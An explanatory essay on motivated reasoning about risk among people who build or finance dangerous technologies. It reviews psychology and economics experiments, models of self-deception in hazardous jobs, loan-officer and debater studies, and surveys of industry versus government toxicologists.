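# Motivated reasoning about risk among people who build dangerous technologies

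## What motivated reasoning about risk is and how it can be detected

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion a person wants, usually without that person noticing. Psychologists and economists have studied it mostly in politics, in health and in people's opinions of themselves. It also matters for dangerous technologies, because much of the judgement about how dangerous they are rests with insiders who design, build, run or finance them and gain from keeping them going. A reactor engineer knows which valves stick, a mortgage banker has seen the loan files, and a virologist knows how often gloves tear. Each of them also stands to lose income, standing or the point of many years' work if the hazard turns out to be serious. The people with the best information about a hazard therefore often have the strongest motive to misjudge it, and an outsider who hears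 them give a low estimate of the risk can't easily tell whether it comes from their information or their motive.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

Most later research starts from a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. On her account, a directional goal influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. The person then tries to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and gives up the conclusion if the case doesn't hold together. People believe what they want to believe, she wrote, "only to the extent that reason permits". The process feels objective to them because they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that a different goal would have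 led them to consult a different part.

In one experiment Kunda describes, participants read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine speeds up the disease were less persuaded than people with nothing to fear from the result. They listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated its various features as less sound, but they still told the strong features from the weak ones. A motivated expert's review of a study may therefore look much like a careful expert's when read line by line.

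Wanting to be right does not reliably prevent motivated reasoning. In other studies that Kunda reviews, people kept judging research with unwelcome findings more harshly even after experimenters told them to be objective. They stopped only when the experimenters asked what they would have thought of the same study had it found the opposite. Kunda also suspected that high stakes could make the bias worse, because a person who would suffer badly for being wrong has more reason to build a thorough justification. Nobody had seriously tested that idea when she wrote.

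Estimates of rare accidents leave a lot of room for motivated reasoning, because the data are thin and the models are disputable. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that motivated reasoning seems especially common where information is ambiguous. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that educated and analytically able people are often better at explaining away what they do not want to hear, and cite experiments in which the most numerate participants were the most prone to do so on politically charged questions. But *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a later attempt to reproduce the numeracy result, found only weak evidence for it. Training may not protect insiders from motivated reasoning, but there is no firm evidence that it makes them more prone to it.

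### What it is not

Lying is the easiest neighbour to separate. A liar holds one figure and gives another, whereas a motivated reasoner believes the figure he gives.

Willful blindness means avoiding information that might force an unwelcome conclusion. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Bénabou and Tirole describe a wider habit, which they call strategic ignorance, in people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test. Motivated reasoning can occur without such avoidance, because a person can look at all the evidence and still misread it.

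In everyday speech, denial means refusing to accept something in plain view. Most people can't do this if Kunda is right that reason limits what they can persuade themselves to believe. Bénabou and Tirole use "reality denial" more narrowly, to mean failing to revise a belief properly after bad news while the feared outcome is still uncertain. This is motivated reasoning applied to warnings. It is rewarding partly because of what economists call anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread people feel now about what they expect later. For example, an engineer who decides that a crack is harmless sleeps better that night, even if the crack later proves dangerous.

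Motivated reasoning is harder to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence, because both produce low estimates of risk. Bénabou and Tirole propose looking at the direction of the error. A built-in tendency to overrate oneself should produce errors in the same direction everywhere, while motivated beliefs err in whichever direction is useful to the person. Their example is a successful student who underrates her own talent, attributing her past results to easy exams, because she needs a reason to keep studying. They add that people defend motivated beliefs with anger, which someone who had merely miscalculated would have no reason to feel when corrected.

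### Four explanations of a low estimate

Suppose an insider's stated risk estimate, the probability of harm a person gives in a survey, interview or public statement, is well below what outsiders give. There are four possible explanations. The insider may know more. The difference may come from selection, because people who already saw less risk were more likely to join. The insider's belief may be motivated. Or the insider may be making a strategic statement, a public claim about risk that differs from what the speaker privately believes. We would expect to see different things depending on which explanation is correct.

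| If the cause is | Before joining, the person's estimate is | After joining, or as the stake grows | In private, and with their own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | Like other people's | It falls as the person learns, and outsiders who see the same information come to agree | They act on the low estimate |
| Selection | Already low | It changes little | They act on the low estimate |
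| Motivated belief | Like other people's | It falls with the stake, even without new information | They act on the low estimate |
| Strategic statement | Like other people's | The public figure falls and the private one does not | They act on a higher estimate |

Real cases will mix these. A chemist may join a firm because she sees little danger in its products, learn there that some of her remaining worries were mistaken, and talk herself out of the others.

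Selection has misled researchers before. An early study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Kunda points out that this may not have been wishful thinking, because the smokers may have thought smoking less dangerous before they saw the report. To address this problem, she had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men, whose health the article did not threaten, showed no such difference. This design separates personal threat from prior belief better than the smoking study did, but it assumes that the men and women held the same general beliefs about caffeine.

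Critics of an industry tend to give too little credit to its insiders' better knowledge. Even refusing to believe a warning can be sound. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that when a report contradicts much of what a person knows, an unreliable source may be the more likely explanation. For example, when a new sensor gives a bad reading, an operator who has seen thirty years of good ones is often right to blame the sensor.

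### Why a belief alone cannot reveal a motive

A small calculation makes the difficulty exact. Take a person who gives a design a 50% chance of being unsafe. A warning then appears that is four times likelier if the design is unsafe than if it is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

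The prior odds are 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the warning, is 4. So the posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Someone with the same starting point might underweight the warning by using the square root of the ratio, 2 instead of 4. Their odds would then be 2 to 1, or 67%. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) models motivated reasoners as acting as if they had received a second signal, one they wished for. In this example, the second signal would be an imaginary reassurance that halves the odds.

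But an unbiased person who began at one in three also arrives at 67%, because prior odds of 1 to 2 multiplied by the full factor of 4 give 2 to 1. Anyone who meets these two people after the warning will find that they hold the same estimate.

A second warning of the same strength would separate them, since the first person would move to 80% and the second to 89%. That helps only an observer who knows that the true ratio is 4, and with real hazards the ratio is usually part of the dispute. A third person, who also began at 50% and honestly thinks such warnings are only twice as likely from an unsafe design, will match the motivated reasoner through every warning that follows. The political scientist Andrew Little proves a general result of this kind in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In a natural model of people who care about both accuracy and the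 conclusion, everyone with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. Critics therefore cannot prove that an insider is biased by pointing to a weak response to bad news, nor can the insider disprove it by showing that some reasonable starting point would justify that response.

People can also underweight evidence of danger without any motive. Some respond too little to evidence of every kind, and *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) warns that different biases can produce the same change in belief. Reactions to good news can partly distinguish them. If someone thinks a design has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then sees a reassuring test result that is four times as likely from a safe design, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 20%. Someone who underreacts to all evidence might stop at 33%, while someone who wants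 the design to be safe would go down to 20%. Several experiments have found that people respond more fully to good news than to bad, but Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers still dispute whether this is partly a statistical artefact of how the experiments were run.

### Tests that can

The calculation leaves out how the person came to hold the belief and what they do with it, and tests for a motive have to examine one or the other.

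The cleanest test for motivated reasoning assigns the incentive at random. If a coin toss decides who gains from a conclusion, the two groups start with the same beliefs on average, and neither has chosen its side. The political scientist Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a test will succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the motive itself. Experimenters have done so with pay and with assigned roles. From the 1990s on, some also varied when people learned their side, and Little and Nunnari (2025) applied this method to political questions in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* An unbiased reasoner should reach the same conclusion whatever order the facts arrive in. When participants read about a ballot proposition before learning which side they had to argue, those arguing for it were about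 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side first, the gap was nearly 12%. In a companion study, participants only evaluated propositions, and learning their own party's position first made no difference. An engineer who must defend a design at a review is more like the participants who had to argue.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes a way to test for a motive without assigning one. The experimenter asks a person for their median guess at a quantity, meaning a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. The person then receives a message that the true value is above or below the guess, and says how much they trust the source. Because the person considers both messages equally likely, neither is evidence about the source's honesty. Greater trust in the more welcome message therefore reveals a preference.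 In principle, researchers could ask reactor engineers such a question about failure rates.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, so evidence from real industries has to come from weaker tests. One such test compares people's views of a risk before they join an industry with their views some years after. Because it compares each person with their earlier self, differences in who chose to join can't explain the change. Better knowledge still could, since people learn about the hazard in the same years in which they acquire a stake in it. Ruling that out requires a second group who learned the same things without the stake, such as equally trained specialists with a different kind of employer.

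Personal choices can help test whether people sincerely believe what they say about risk. A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from choices that put a person's own interests at stake, such as leaving a job or, for bankers before 2008, buying a house. Bénabou and Tirole likewise see signs of denial when people ignore accumulating warnings and neither change their life plans nor sell risky investments. A person who stakes savings on a low estimate of risk probably believes it, which is evidence against a strategic statement but does not distinguish between the three sincere explanations (see the last column of the table). Choices also depend on needs, since a worker may stay in a house beside the plant because he cannot afford another. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) analyses a related problem with paying people for accurate forecasts. If an engineer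 would lose her job in an accident, prize money is worth more to her in that event, so she may bet on the accident more heavily than she believes in it. The paper identifies research on motivated beliefs as especially likely to suffer from this kind of measurement error and offers a way to correct for it.

The last test compares private records with public claims. Emails, minutes and internal forecasts that are gloomier than the press release suggest that the public statement was strategic. If the records match the release, the sincere explanations remain possible, but the records can still show how the company reached its conclusion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that analyse data, argues that the intermediate steps must be examined because an unbiased analyst and one seeking a favoured result can reach the same answer. In a company those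 steps might be the drafts of a safety case, or the date on which a team stopped running tests. Private records are not always reliable or complete, since managers who expect lawyers to read their memos will write accordingly, and a willfully blind organization may have little on file because nobody commissioned the study. Courts have dealt with willful blindness by other means. In the 2011 patent case the judges used a company's conduct as evidence of what it believed, and they held, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), that proof of willful blindness "can substitute for actual knowledge".

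## How pay and role change what a person believes

If people reason towards conclusions they want, giving them a new reason to want a conclusion should make them more likely to believe it. Researchers have tested this by threatening volunteers with shocks, assigning people a side to argue, and changing how professionals are paid.

### A worker who chooses what to believe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of why someone in a dangerous job might underrate the danger. Their paper, *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, is named for the discomfort people feel when two beliefs clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I took a job that could kill me". In the model, workers dislike being afraid and have some control over what they believe, but once they adopt a belief they keep it. Safety equipment comes on the market only after they have started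 the job, and they decide whether to buy it based on the belief they adopted before it was available.

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 5%, an accident would cost the worker 1,000, and equipment that fully prevents it costs 30. Without the equipment, his expected loss is 50, so buying it leaves him 20 better off on average. A worker who has settled on a chance of 2% expects to lose only 20 without the equipment, so he refuses to buy it. His false belief leaves him better off overall only if, in the years before the equipment arrived, it spared him fear that he would have paid more than 20 to avoid.

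It isn't obvious that 2% is the best belief for him. He will buy the equipment if he believes the risk is above 3%, because its price is 3% of 1,000. Suppose also that each percentage point of believed risk causes him a fixed amount of fear, either 4 or 10.

| Believed chance of an accident | Buys the equipment? | Equipment or expected accident cost | Total cost if each point of fear costs 4 | Total cost if each point of fear costs 10 |
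|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | Yes | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Just over 3% | Yes | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| 2% | No | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| 0% | No | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A mildly fearful worker does best to believe the risk is just above 3%, where he worries less than he should but still buys the equipment. A very fearful worker does best to believe it is zero. Zero becomes the better choice once each percentage point of believed risk makes him worse off by about 6.7, because the relief of going from 3% to zero then makes up for the 20 he loses by refusing the equipment. A worker who could choose his belief freely would never stop at 2%, because he would lose the full 20 and still feel some fear. A real worker who stops there probably can't find a good enough argument for going lower, which is the limit Kunda described.

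Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws can leave such workers better off. A rule forcing the very fearful worker to buy the equipment would save him 20 on average, and he could go on believing there was no danger.

In this example the worker bears the whole loss, but many insiders do not. If an accident would cost a plant manager 100 and the plant's neighbours 900, the equipment is worth only 5 to him personally, and a selfish manager would refuse to pay 30 for it even if he knew the true risk. A false belief would not change his decision, so he loses nothing by holding it and keeps whatever relief from fear or guilt it brings. The model therefore predicts the most distortion where other people bear the loss. Bénabou's *Groupthink* uses a similar trade-off to explain how denial spreads among colleagues. In his model, present feelings count for more the longer the uncertainty lasts,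 which would make denial more tempting for accidents that may be decades away.

Workers generally have some awareness of the hazards of their jobs. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers' perceptions of risk were positively correlated with the risk of their industry. This rules out a crude version of the theory in which everyone in a dangerous job believes it is safe, but workers may still underestimate the risk. If people in an industry with a 10% risk believed it was 6%, and people in one with a 5% risk believed it was 3%, their perceptions would correlate perfectly with the true risks and still be far too low.

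### Fear and unwelcome news

The model's central claim is that people see less danger when seeing it would frighten them. Engelmann, Lebreton, Salem-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), with 1,714 participants in five experiments. Participants were less likely to identify a visual pattern correctly when it meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. The experimenters chose which patterns were threatening, so participants had not chosen the danger themselves, and seeing less of it did not protect them.

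The effect was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous, and it disappeared when the stake was a possible gain. If that holds outside the laboratory, fear of an accident or of losing a job may distort an insider's judgement more than the prospect of a bonus does.

Another group of experiments measures how people revise a probability after good and bad news. Bénabou reviews two, by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, in which participants received several rounds of information about how they ranked in intelligence. Eil and Rao also ranked them on physical attractiveness. In both experiments people revised their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to Bayes' rule after good news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score at the end. Neither pattern appeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on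 the person. A warning about an engineer's own design may be closer to a low intelligence score than to a random rank, because it is also news about her competence.

Bénabou also cites a study of professionals by Choi and Lou, who used the boldness of mutual fund managers' trades as a measure of confidence. The managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, but did not cut back by a similar amount after a year of trailing it. Trading is an indirect measure of belief, though, and a manager who has just had a bad year may take risks to catch up.

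Later experiments have not found that people respond more strongly to good news than to bad. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared how people revised beliefs about their own ability, about events that would earn them money and about events in which they had no stake. People departed from Bayes' rule in much the same way in all three cases, so Coutts warns against treating an uneven response to news as a sign of a motive. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, looked only at financial stakes. His participants came close to Bayes' rule on average, and he found no sizeable subgroup who favoured good news.

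Part of the disagreement may come from how much the participants had to interpret. Coutts and Barron told people how reliable each signal was, so motivated reasoning could distort little except the arithmetic. Engelmann and colleagues made people judge for themselves what they were looking at. Financial stakes have also biased people's forecasts. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou cites, participants became buyers or sellers at some future price, and their forecasts of that price varied with whether they would gain from a high or a low one, even though they earned money for accuracy. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Möbius and colleagues also told participants how reliable the signals were and still found the bias.

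This leaves fairly weak evidence for a general tendency to discount bad news. There is better evidence that people misread ambiguous signs of something they fear. That evidence is also closer to the insider's situation, because an odd vibration or a borderline test result doesn't come with a stated reliability.

### Taking a side

Insiders usually have a role as well as a stake. They present designs at reviews, answer regulators' questions and reassure investors. Several experiments have isolated the effect of such a role by assigning it at random.

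Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the materials from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and the pair then bargained over a settlement. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' side guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers' side. When they read the file first, the gap was about $6,900. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

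Both groups had the same facts and the same interests by the time they made their guesses, so knowing their role early seems to have changed how the students read the facts. Little and Nunnari's later experiment with ballot propositions found the same pattern. In a company, people nearly always learn their role first. An engineer, for example, joins the project before reading the test data.

*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and colleagues, tested how pay affects advisers' judgement. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a less informed client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned of the commission before evaluating the investments and others afterwards, but all of them knew about it when they gave their advice. Those who learned of it first were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. Greed alone can't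 explain the difference, because both groups were offered the same commission. An adviser who knows about the money from the start can arrive at a convenient judgement and feel honest about it, whereas one who has already judged the other investment to be better must knowingly give bad advice to earn the commission.

Students in a laboratory have little experience of arguing for a living, so Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. Organizers of such competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed the debaters after they had prepared but before anyone spoke, and again after the debate. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries completed 4,854 surveys covering 19 motions.

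The study used three measures of belief. First, debaters gave the probability that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Second, debaters estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win in most of the other rooms, so that confidence in their own speaking would not affect the answer. Third, they divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion.

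Being assigned a side shifted debaters' factual beliefs and confidence by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. A standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average, so this shift was noticeable but well within the ordinary spread of opinion. The evidence that the assigned side affected the charity choice was weak. On two of the three measures, fifteen minutes of preparing a randomly assigned case divided the debaters more than their political attitudes did.

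Overall, the shifts were only about 21% as large as the average shift in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may pick divisive issues, or that journals may favour large effects. Either would be a reason to discount the larger laboratory results, including the gap between the two sides in the Texas lawsuit.

After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters could list more opposing arguments than before, but the gap between the two sides' beliefs stayed about the same. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. Judges at the competitions correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the bias persisted in a community that knew about it.

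The researchers traced part of the effect to preparation. Debaters spent more effort thinking of arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for this when they judged how strong the case was. An engineer who spends a year assembling the safety case for a reactor could make the same mistake, even without wanting to believe the reactor is safe. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also received higher scores, which suggests that sincere advocates are more convincing. If so, companies that choose their most persuasive people to speak about risk may be choosing people who have convinced themselves.

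### Loan officers paid by volume

An experienced risk assessor whose employer changes their pay is a closer parallel to the insider. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, typically aged 35 with ten years' experience. The officers assessed real applications for unsecured small-business loans, mostly a few thousand dollars each. A large lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session an officer judged six files. Four were loans that had performed well, one was a loan that had gone bad and one was an application the lender had turned down, but the officers did not know the proportions.

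The researchers assigned a pay scheme at random for each session. The table gives the payments in rupees per file, followed by the unadjusted average results. "Strict" refers to what the paper calls high-powered incentives, and "volume" refers to the origination bonus.

| | Baseline | Strict | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if approved and repaid | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Pay if approved and defaulted | 0 | −100 | 20 |
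| Pay if declined | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all files approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Share of bad loans approved | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Average quality rating, out of 100 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 72.5 |

An officer who cared only about money would approve a loan under the baseline scheme if it had at least a 50% chance of being repaid, and under the strict scheme if the chance was at least two in three. Under the volume scheme, the officer would approve every loan without reading the file. Officers on volume pay still turned down about one file in six, and Cole and colleagues think these officers were protecting their professional reputation. But after adjustment, volume pay raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points. Cole and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and Ben-David, who looked at a US bank that changed how it paid its staff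 and found that volume incentives also led to more risk-taking and worse loans there.

Officers can approve loans they believe to be bad, so Cole and colleagues also measured belief by having the officers rate each applicant on 15 criteria, giving a score from 0 to 100 in which higher meant safer. The score did not affect the officers' pay, and the researchers told them that the staff running the sessions would never review it. Cole and colleagues report that officers on volume pay gave higher scores, and conclude that the incentive distorted their perception of credit risk. They add that loans approved under volume pay could therefore be worse than loans approved under stricter pay, yet look safer on the bank's own ratings.

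The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on approvals. The paper's introduction reports inflation of up to 0.3 standard deviations, but the detailed results give 0.13 to 0.16. For the overall score, the figure is 0.145, a little over two points out of 100 and only marginally significant. When the researchers ran a second analysis that controlled for the officer and the file, the effect on the overall score fell to 0.006 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point. The effect on approvals fell only slightly, from 8.3 to 7.9 percentage points.

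Random assignment makes both analyses fair, but the second is more precise. Some officers rate generously and others harshly, whatever their pay. Adjusting for these habits and for differences between files raised the share of variation in scores that the analysis explained from about 15% to over 60%, and halved the margin of error. An effect of 0.145 is well outside the second analysis's plausible range of roughly −0.07 to 0.08. Generous raters probably happened to be on volume pay a little more often. The unadjusted averages also fit the theory badly, because officers on strict pay, who had the most reason to be suspicious, gave the highest scores.

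Even if the inflation is real, wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers on volume pay may have looked less carefully and so found fewer warning signs, although the number of sections they read did not fall significantly once the analysis adjusted for other differences. Officers may also have feared looking foolish for approving a loan they had scored badly, and deliberately raised the score to match the decision, although nobody was going to check the form. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations. The scores predicted default under every pay scheme, so officers on volume pay could still tell better loans from worse ones.

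Pay incentives led the loan officers in the experiment to approve more loans, including more bad ones, with little or no change in how they rated the loans. This shows that pay changes how much risk professionals accept, but it remains doubtful whether pay changes how much risk they see. Insiders may not need to deceive themselves before doing something dangerous, though critics of an industry often assume they must.

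This result may not generalize far. The officers changed schemes from one session to the next, and each session lasted about an hour, so their beliefs had little time to settle. An insider may hold the same stake for twenty years and have to defend past decisions as well as present ones. A checklist of 15 criteria may also leave less room for wishful thinking than a single question about whether the loan will be repaid.

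Optimistic officers gave higher scores regardless of how they were paid, and officers who wrongly ranked themselves in the top tenth for performance read fewer sections of the file. But these traits did little to explain which officers responded most to a change in pay. A bank that hired only optimists would get low estimates of risk even without incentives, which is how selection could explain low estimates across an industry.

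### Paying people to be right

Akerlof and Dickens's model implies that motivated reasoning benefits people only when their mistakes have minor consequences, so raising the stakes should reduce it. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this at their two online competitions by varying the prize for accurate answers between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize did not detectably change bias in factual beliefs. Bias in confidence fell somewhat, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

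A tenfold increase sounds decisive, but the sums at stake were small. The researchers paid in lottery tickets, with a chance of winning that depended on how close the stated probability was to the truth. Under their formula, giving the wrong probability lowers the chance of winning by the square of the error:

lost chance of winning = (stated probability − unbiased probability)²

If being on one side of a debate moves a debater's estimate from 50% to 60%, her chance of winning the prize falls by 0.1 squared, or one percentage point. That is worth 50 cents on a 50-euro prize and 5 cents on a 5-euro prize. The researchers also paid each debater for only two answers, picked at random. The experiment shows that the bias survives a modest penalty, but not whether it would survive one as large as a month's salary.

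Engelmann and colleagues found that paying people more for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when they could make the evidence clearer by trying harder.

The strict scheme for loan officers also paid for good judgement, with much larger penalties relative to their wages. Each bad approval cost an officer 100 rupees, when the typical participant earned about 125 an hour. Officers on this scheme read more of each file and approved fewer bad loans, and the profit on each approved loan rose by around 3% of the typical loan's size. But they also turned down more good borrowers. They had become more cautious but no better overall at telling good loans from bad, and the share of correct decisions stayed at 64%.

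In sessions where officers had to pay to see parts of the file, strict pay led them to buy more information, but this effect disappeared when the researchers delayed the incentive payments by three months. With most hazardous technologies, the consequences of a careless judgement take much longer to appear, and the person who made it may have left the job by then.

These results suggest that a company gets more from rewarding accuracy on questions its employees can check. An engineer offered a bonus for being right about whether a valve holds at a given pressure can test the valve. But she can't find out within her career whether the yearly chance of a major accident is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand, so a bonus for the right answer would give her little reason to doubt the one she prefers.

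## Who rates chemical and nuclear hazards lower, and why

Researchers have studied whether having a stake in an industry affects how experts judge its risks by comparing experts who have similar training but different kinds of employer. Surveys of chemical and nuclear experts have repeatedly found a difference in risk ratings, known as an affiliation effect, and experts who work for industry usually give the lowest ratings. The cause is harder to establish, because people with different employers also tend to differ in their politics, their daily work and what drew them to the job.

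### Cancer in the workplace

For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who assess health hazards at work. They worked for companies, government agencies or universities. Several of her questions were about gaps in the science that experts have to fill with an assumption. One was whether a cancer-causing chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Under the rival linear model, any exposure adds risk in proportion to its size.

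This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose 1,000 units of a chemical cause cancer in 10% of rats, and a million people each absorb one unit. If people respond as rats do, the linear model implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person, or 100 cancers. If there is a threshold at 10 units, there will be no cancers. Giving rats a single unit would not show which model is right, because it would take about 10,000 rats to produce even one extra tumour on average.

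Among the industry scientists, 80% believed that thresholds exist, compared with 61% of university scientists and 37% of government scientists. Lynn also asked whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should be considered a carcinogenic risk to people. 27% of industry scientists agreed, compared with 52% of university scientists and 69% of government scientists. The differences between the three groups remained after she adjusted for age, sex, region, religion and family background.

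Very few of the industry scientists wanted environmental regulations weakened, and 89% favoured reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. This counts a little against the idea that they were just repeating their employers' position, although it is easy to endorse a worthy goal in an interview.

Their politics are a bigger complication. Among scientists who reported voting for Carter or Reagan in 1980, 63% of those who believed in thresholds had chosen Reagan, compared with about 30% of those who doubted them. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values influence scientists' views of risk particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise, as they are with the effects of tiny doses. Conservatives may prefer to work for companies and may also doubt that small exposures do harm, which would link affiliation to views of risk even if nobody's stake had changed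 their mind. Alternatively, working for a company may make people more conservative. Lynn did not adjust for political views, and because she interviewed each person only once, her data can't show which came first.

### When an animal test finds cancer

Three surveys of toxicologists asked a more revealing pair of questions. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. The full article appeared in 1992 under Neil's former surname, Kraus. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, surveyed all 490 members of the Canadian society by mail in 1993 and received 150 replies. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) received replies from 312 of the British society's 857 members.

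One statement was the general claim that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other was that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in people. The table gives the share who agreed with each.

| | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: cancer finding | 22% | 53% | 49% |
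| Canada: animal tests in general | 68% | 68% | 72% |
| Canada: cancer finding | 42% | 56% | 58% |
| Britain: animal tests in general | 52% | 50% | 37% |
| Britain: cancer finding | 30% | 35% | 39% |

In the American survey, industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others about animal tests in general. So in all three countries they trusted animal tests about as much as their colleagues did, or more, except when the tests found cancer. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment similarly found fault with a study when its result threatened them.

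Chance could explain the 16-point gap between industry and universities in Canada, where each group contained only 37 to 60 people. The British groups were larger, with roughly 115 toxicologists in industry and 80 at universities, but their 10-point gap on the cancer statement could also be due to chance. But between the two statements, agreement fell by 22 points among British industry toxicologists and rose by 2 among academics, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

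However, agreement also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had no products to defend. The drop need not reflect motivated reasoning, because cancer tests expose animals to very high doses, which can damage tissue and cause tumours that ordinary exposures would not. In the British survey, 86% of toxicologists thought that animal studies overestimate cancer risks to humans for this reason. Someone who holds that view can consistently trust animal tests in general and doubt the ones that find cancer.

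Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the order of the information, as in the experiments on assigned roles. If toxicologists are really objecting to the high doses, they should object equally often whether they judge a test's design before or after learning its result. If industry toxicologists objected mainly after seeing a result they disliked, that would suggest a motive was influencing their judgment.

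### The defence of insiders

Insiders may see less danger because the danger is smaller than others think, and later opinion on thresholds gives this some support. By 1994, 76% of British toxicologists accepted thresholds for carcinogens that do not damage DNA, but only 32% accepted them for carcinogens that do. Lynn's question had combined the two kinds. If the later majorities were right, her industry scientists were right about carcinogens that do not damage DNA, and her government scientists were right about those that do.

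For radiation, which damages DNA, the evidence has shifted away from thresholds. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, report that a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the research in 2005 and found a stronger case for the linear model. Barke and colleagues also estimate that the choice of radiation standard could change US government spending by more than a trillion dollars, so many people who have never worked in a reactor stand to gain or lose from it.

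Comparing experts with equal training only partly answers the insiders' defence, because people go on learning after they qualify. In Canada, industry toxicologists had more experience testing products, while academic toxicologists did more research and had less experience assessing risks. The industry toxicologists may have learned from that work that most worrying results turn out to be false alarms. They may also have spent years reading evidence that their employers chose to collect. Slovic and colleagues warn that affiliation is correlated with so many other differences that their survey can't identify the cause.

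Government and university scientists are not a neutral standard either, since a regulator's work matters more if hazards are serious, and an academic can build a career on discovering one. In Lynn's interviews, university scientists' level of concern fell between that of industry and government scientists, but in Britain university scientists were the most worried about most hazards. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) distinguishes "protectors", whose role leads them to warn people, from "promoters", who worry about the economic cost of too much caution. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) argues that concern about new technologies among some elite groups partly stands in for ideological criticism of American society. An affiliation effect therefore shows that at least one group is wrong, but it doesn't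 show which group that is.

Toxicologists trusted animal tests less when the tests found cancer, but the Canadian public trusted them more. Among the public, 60% accepted the general statement about animal tests and 82% accepted the cancer finding. This gives some support to company toxicologists who think that people overreact to such results.

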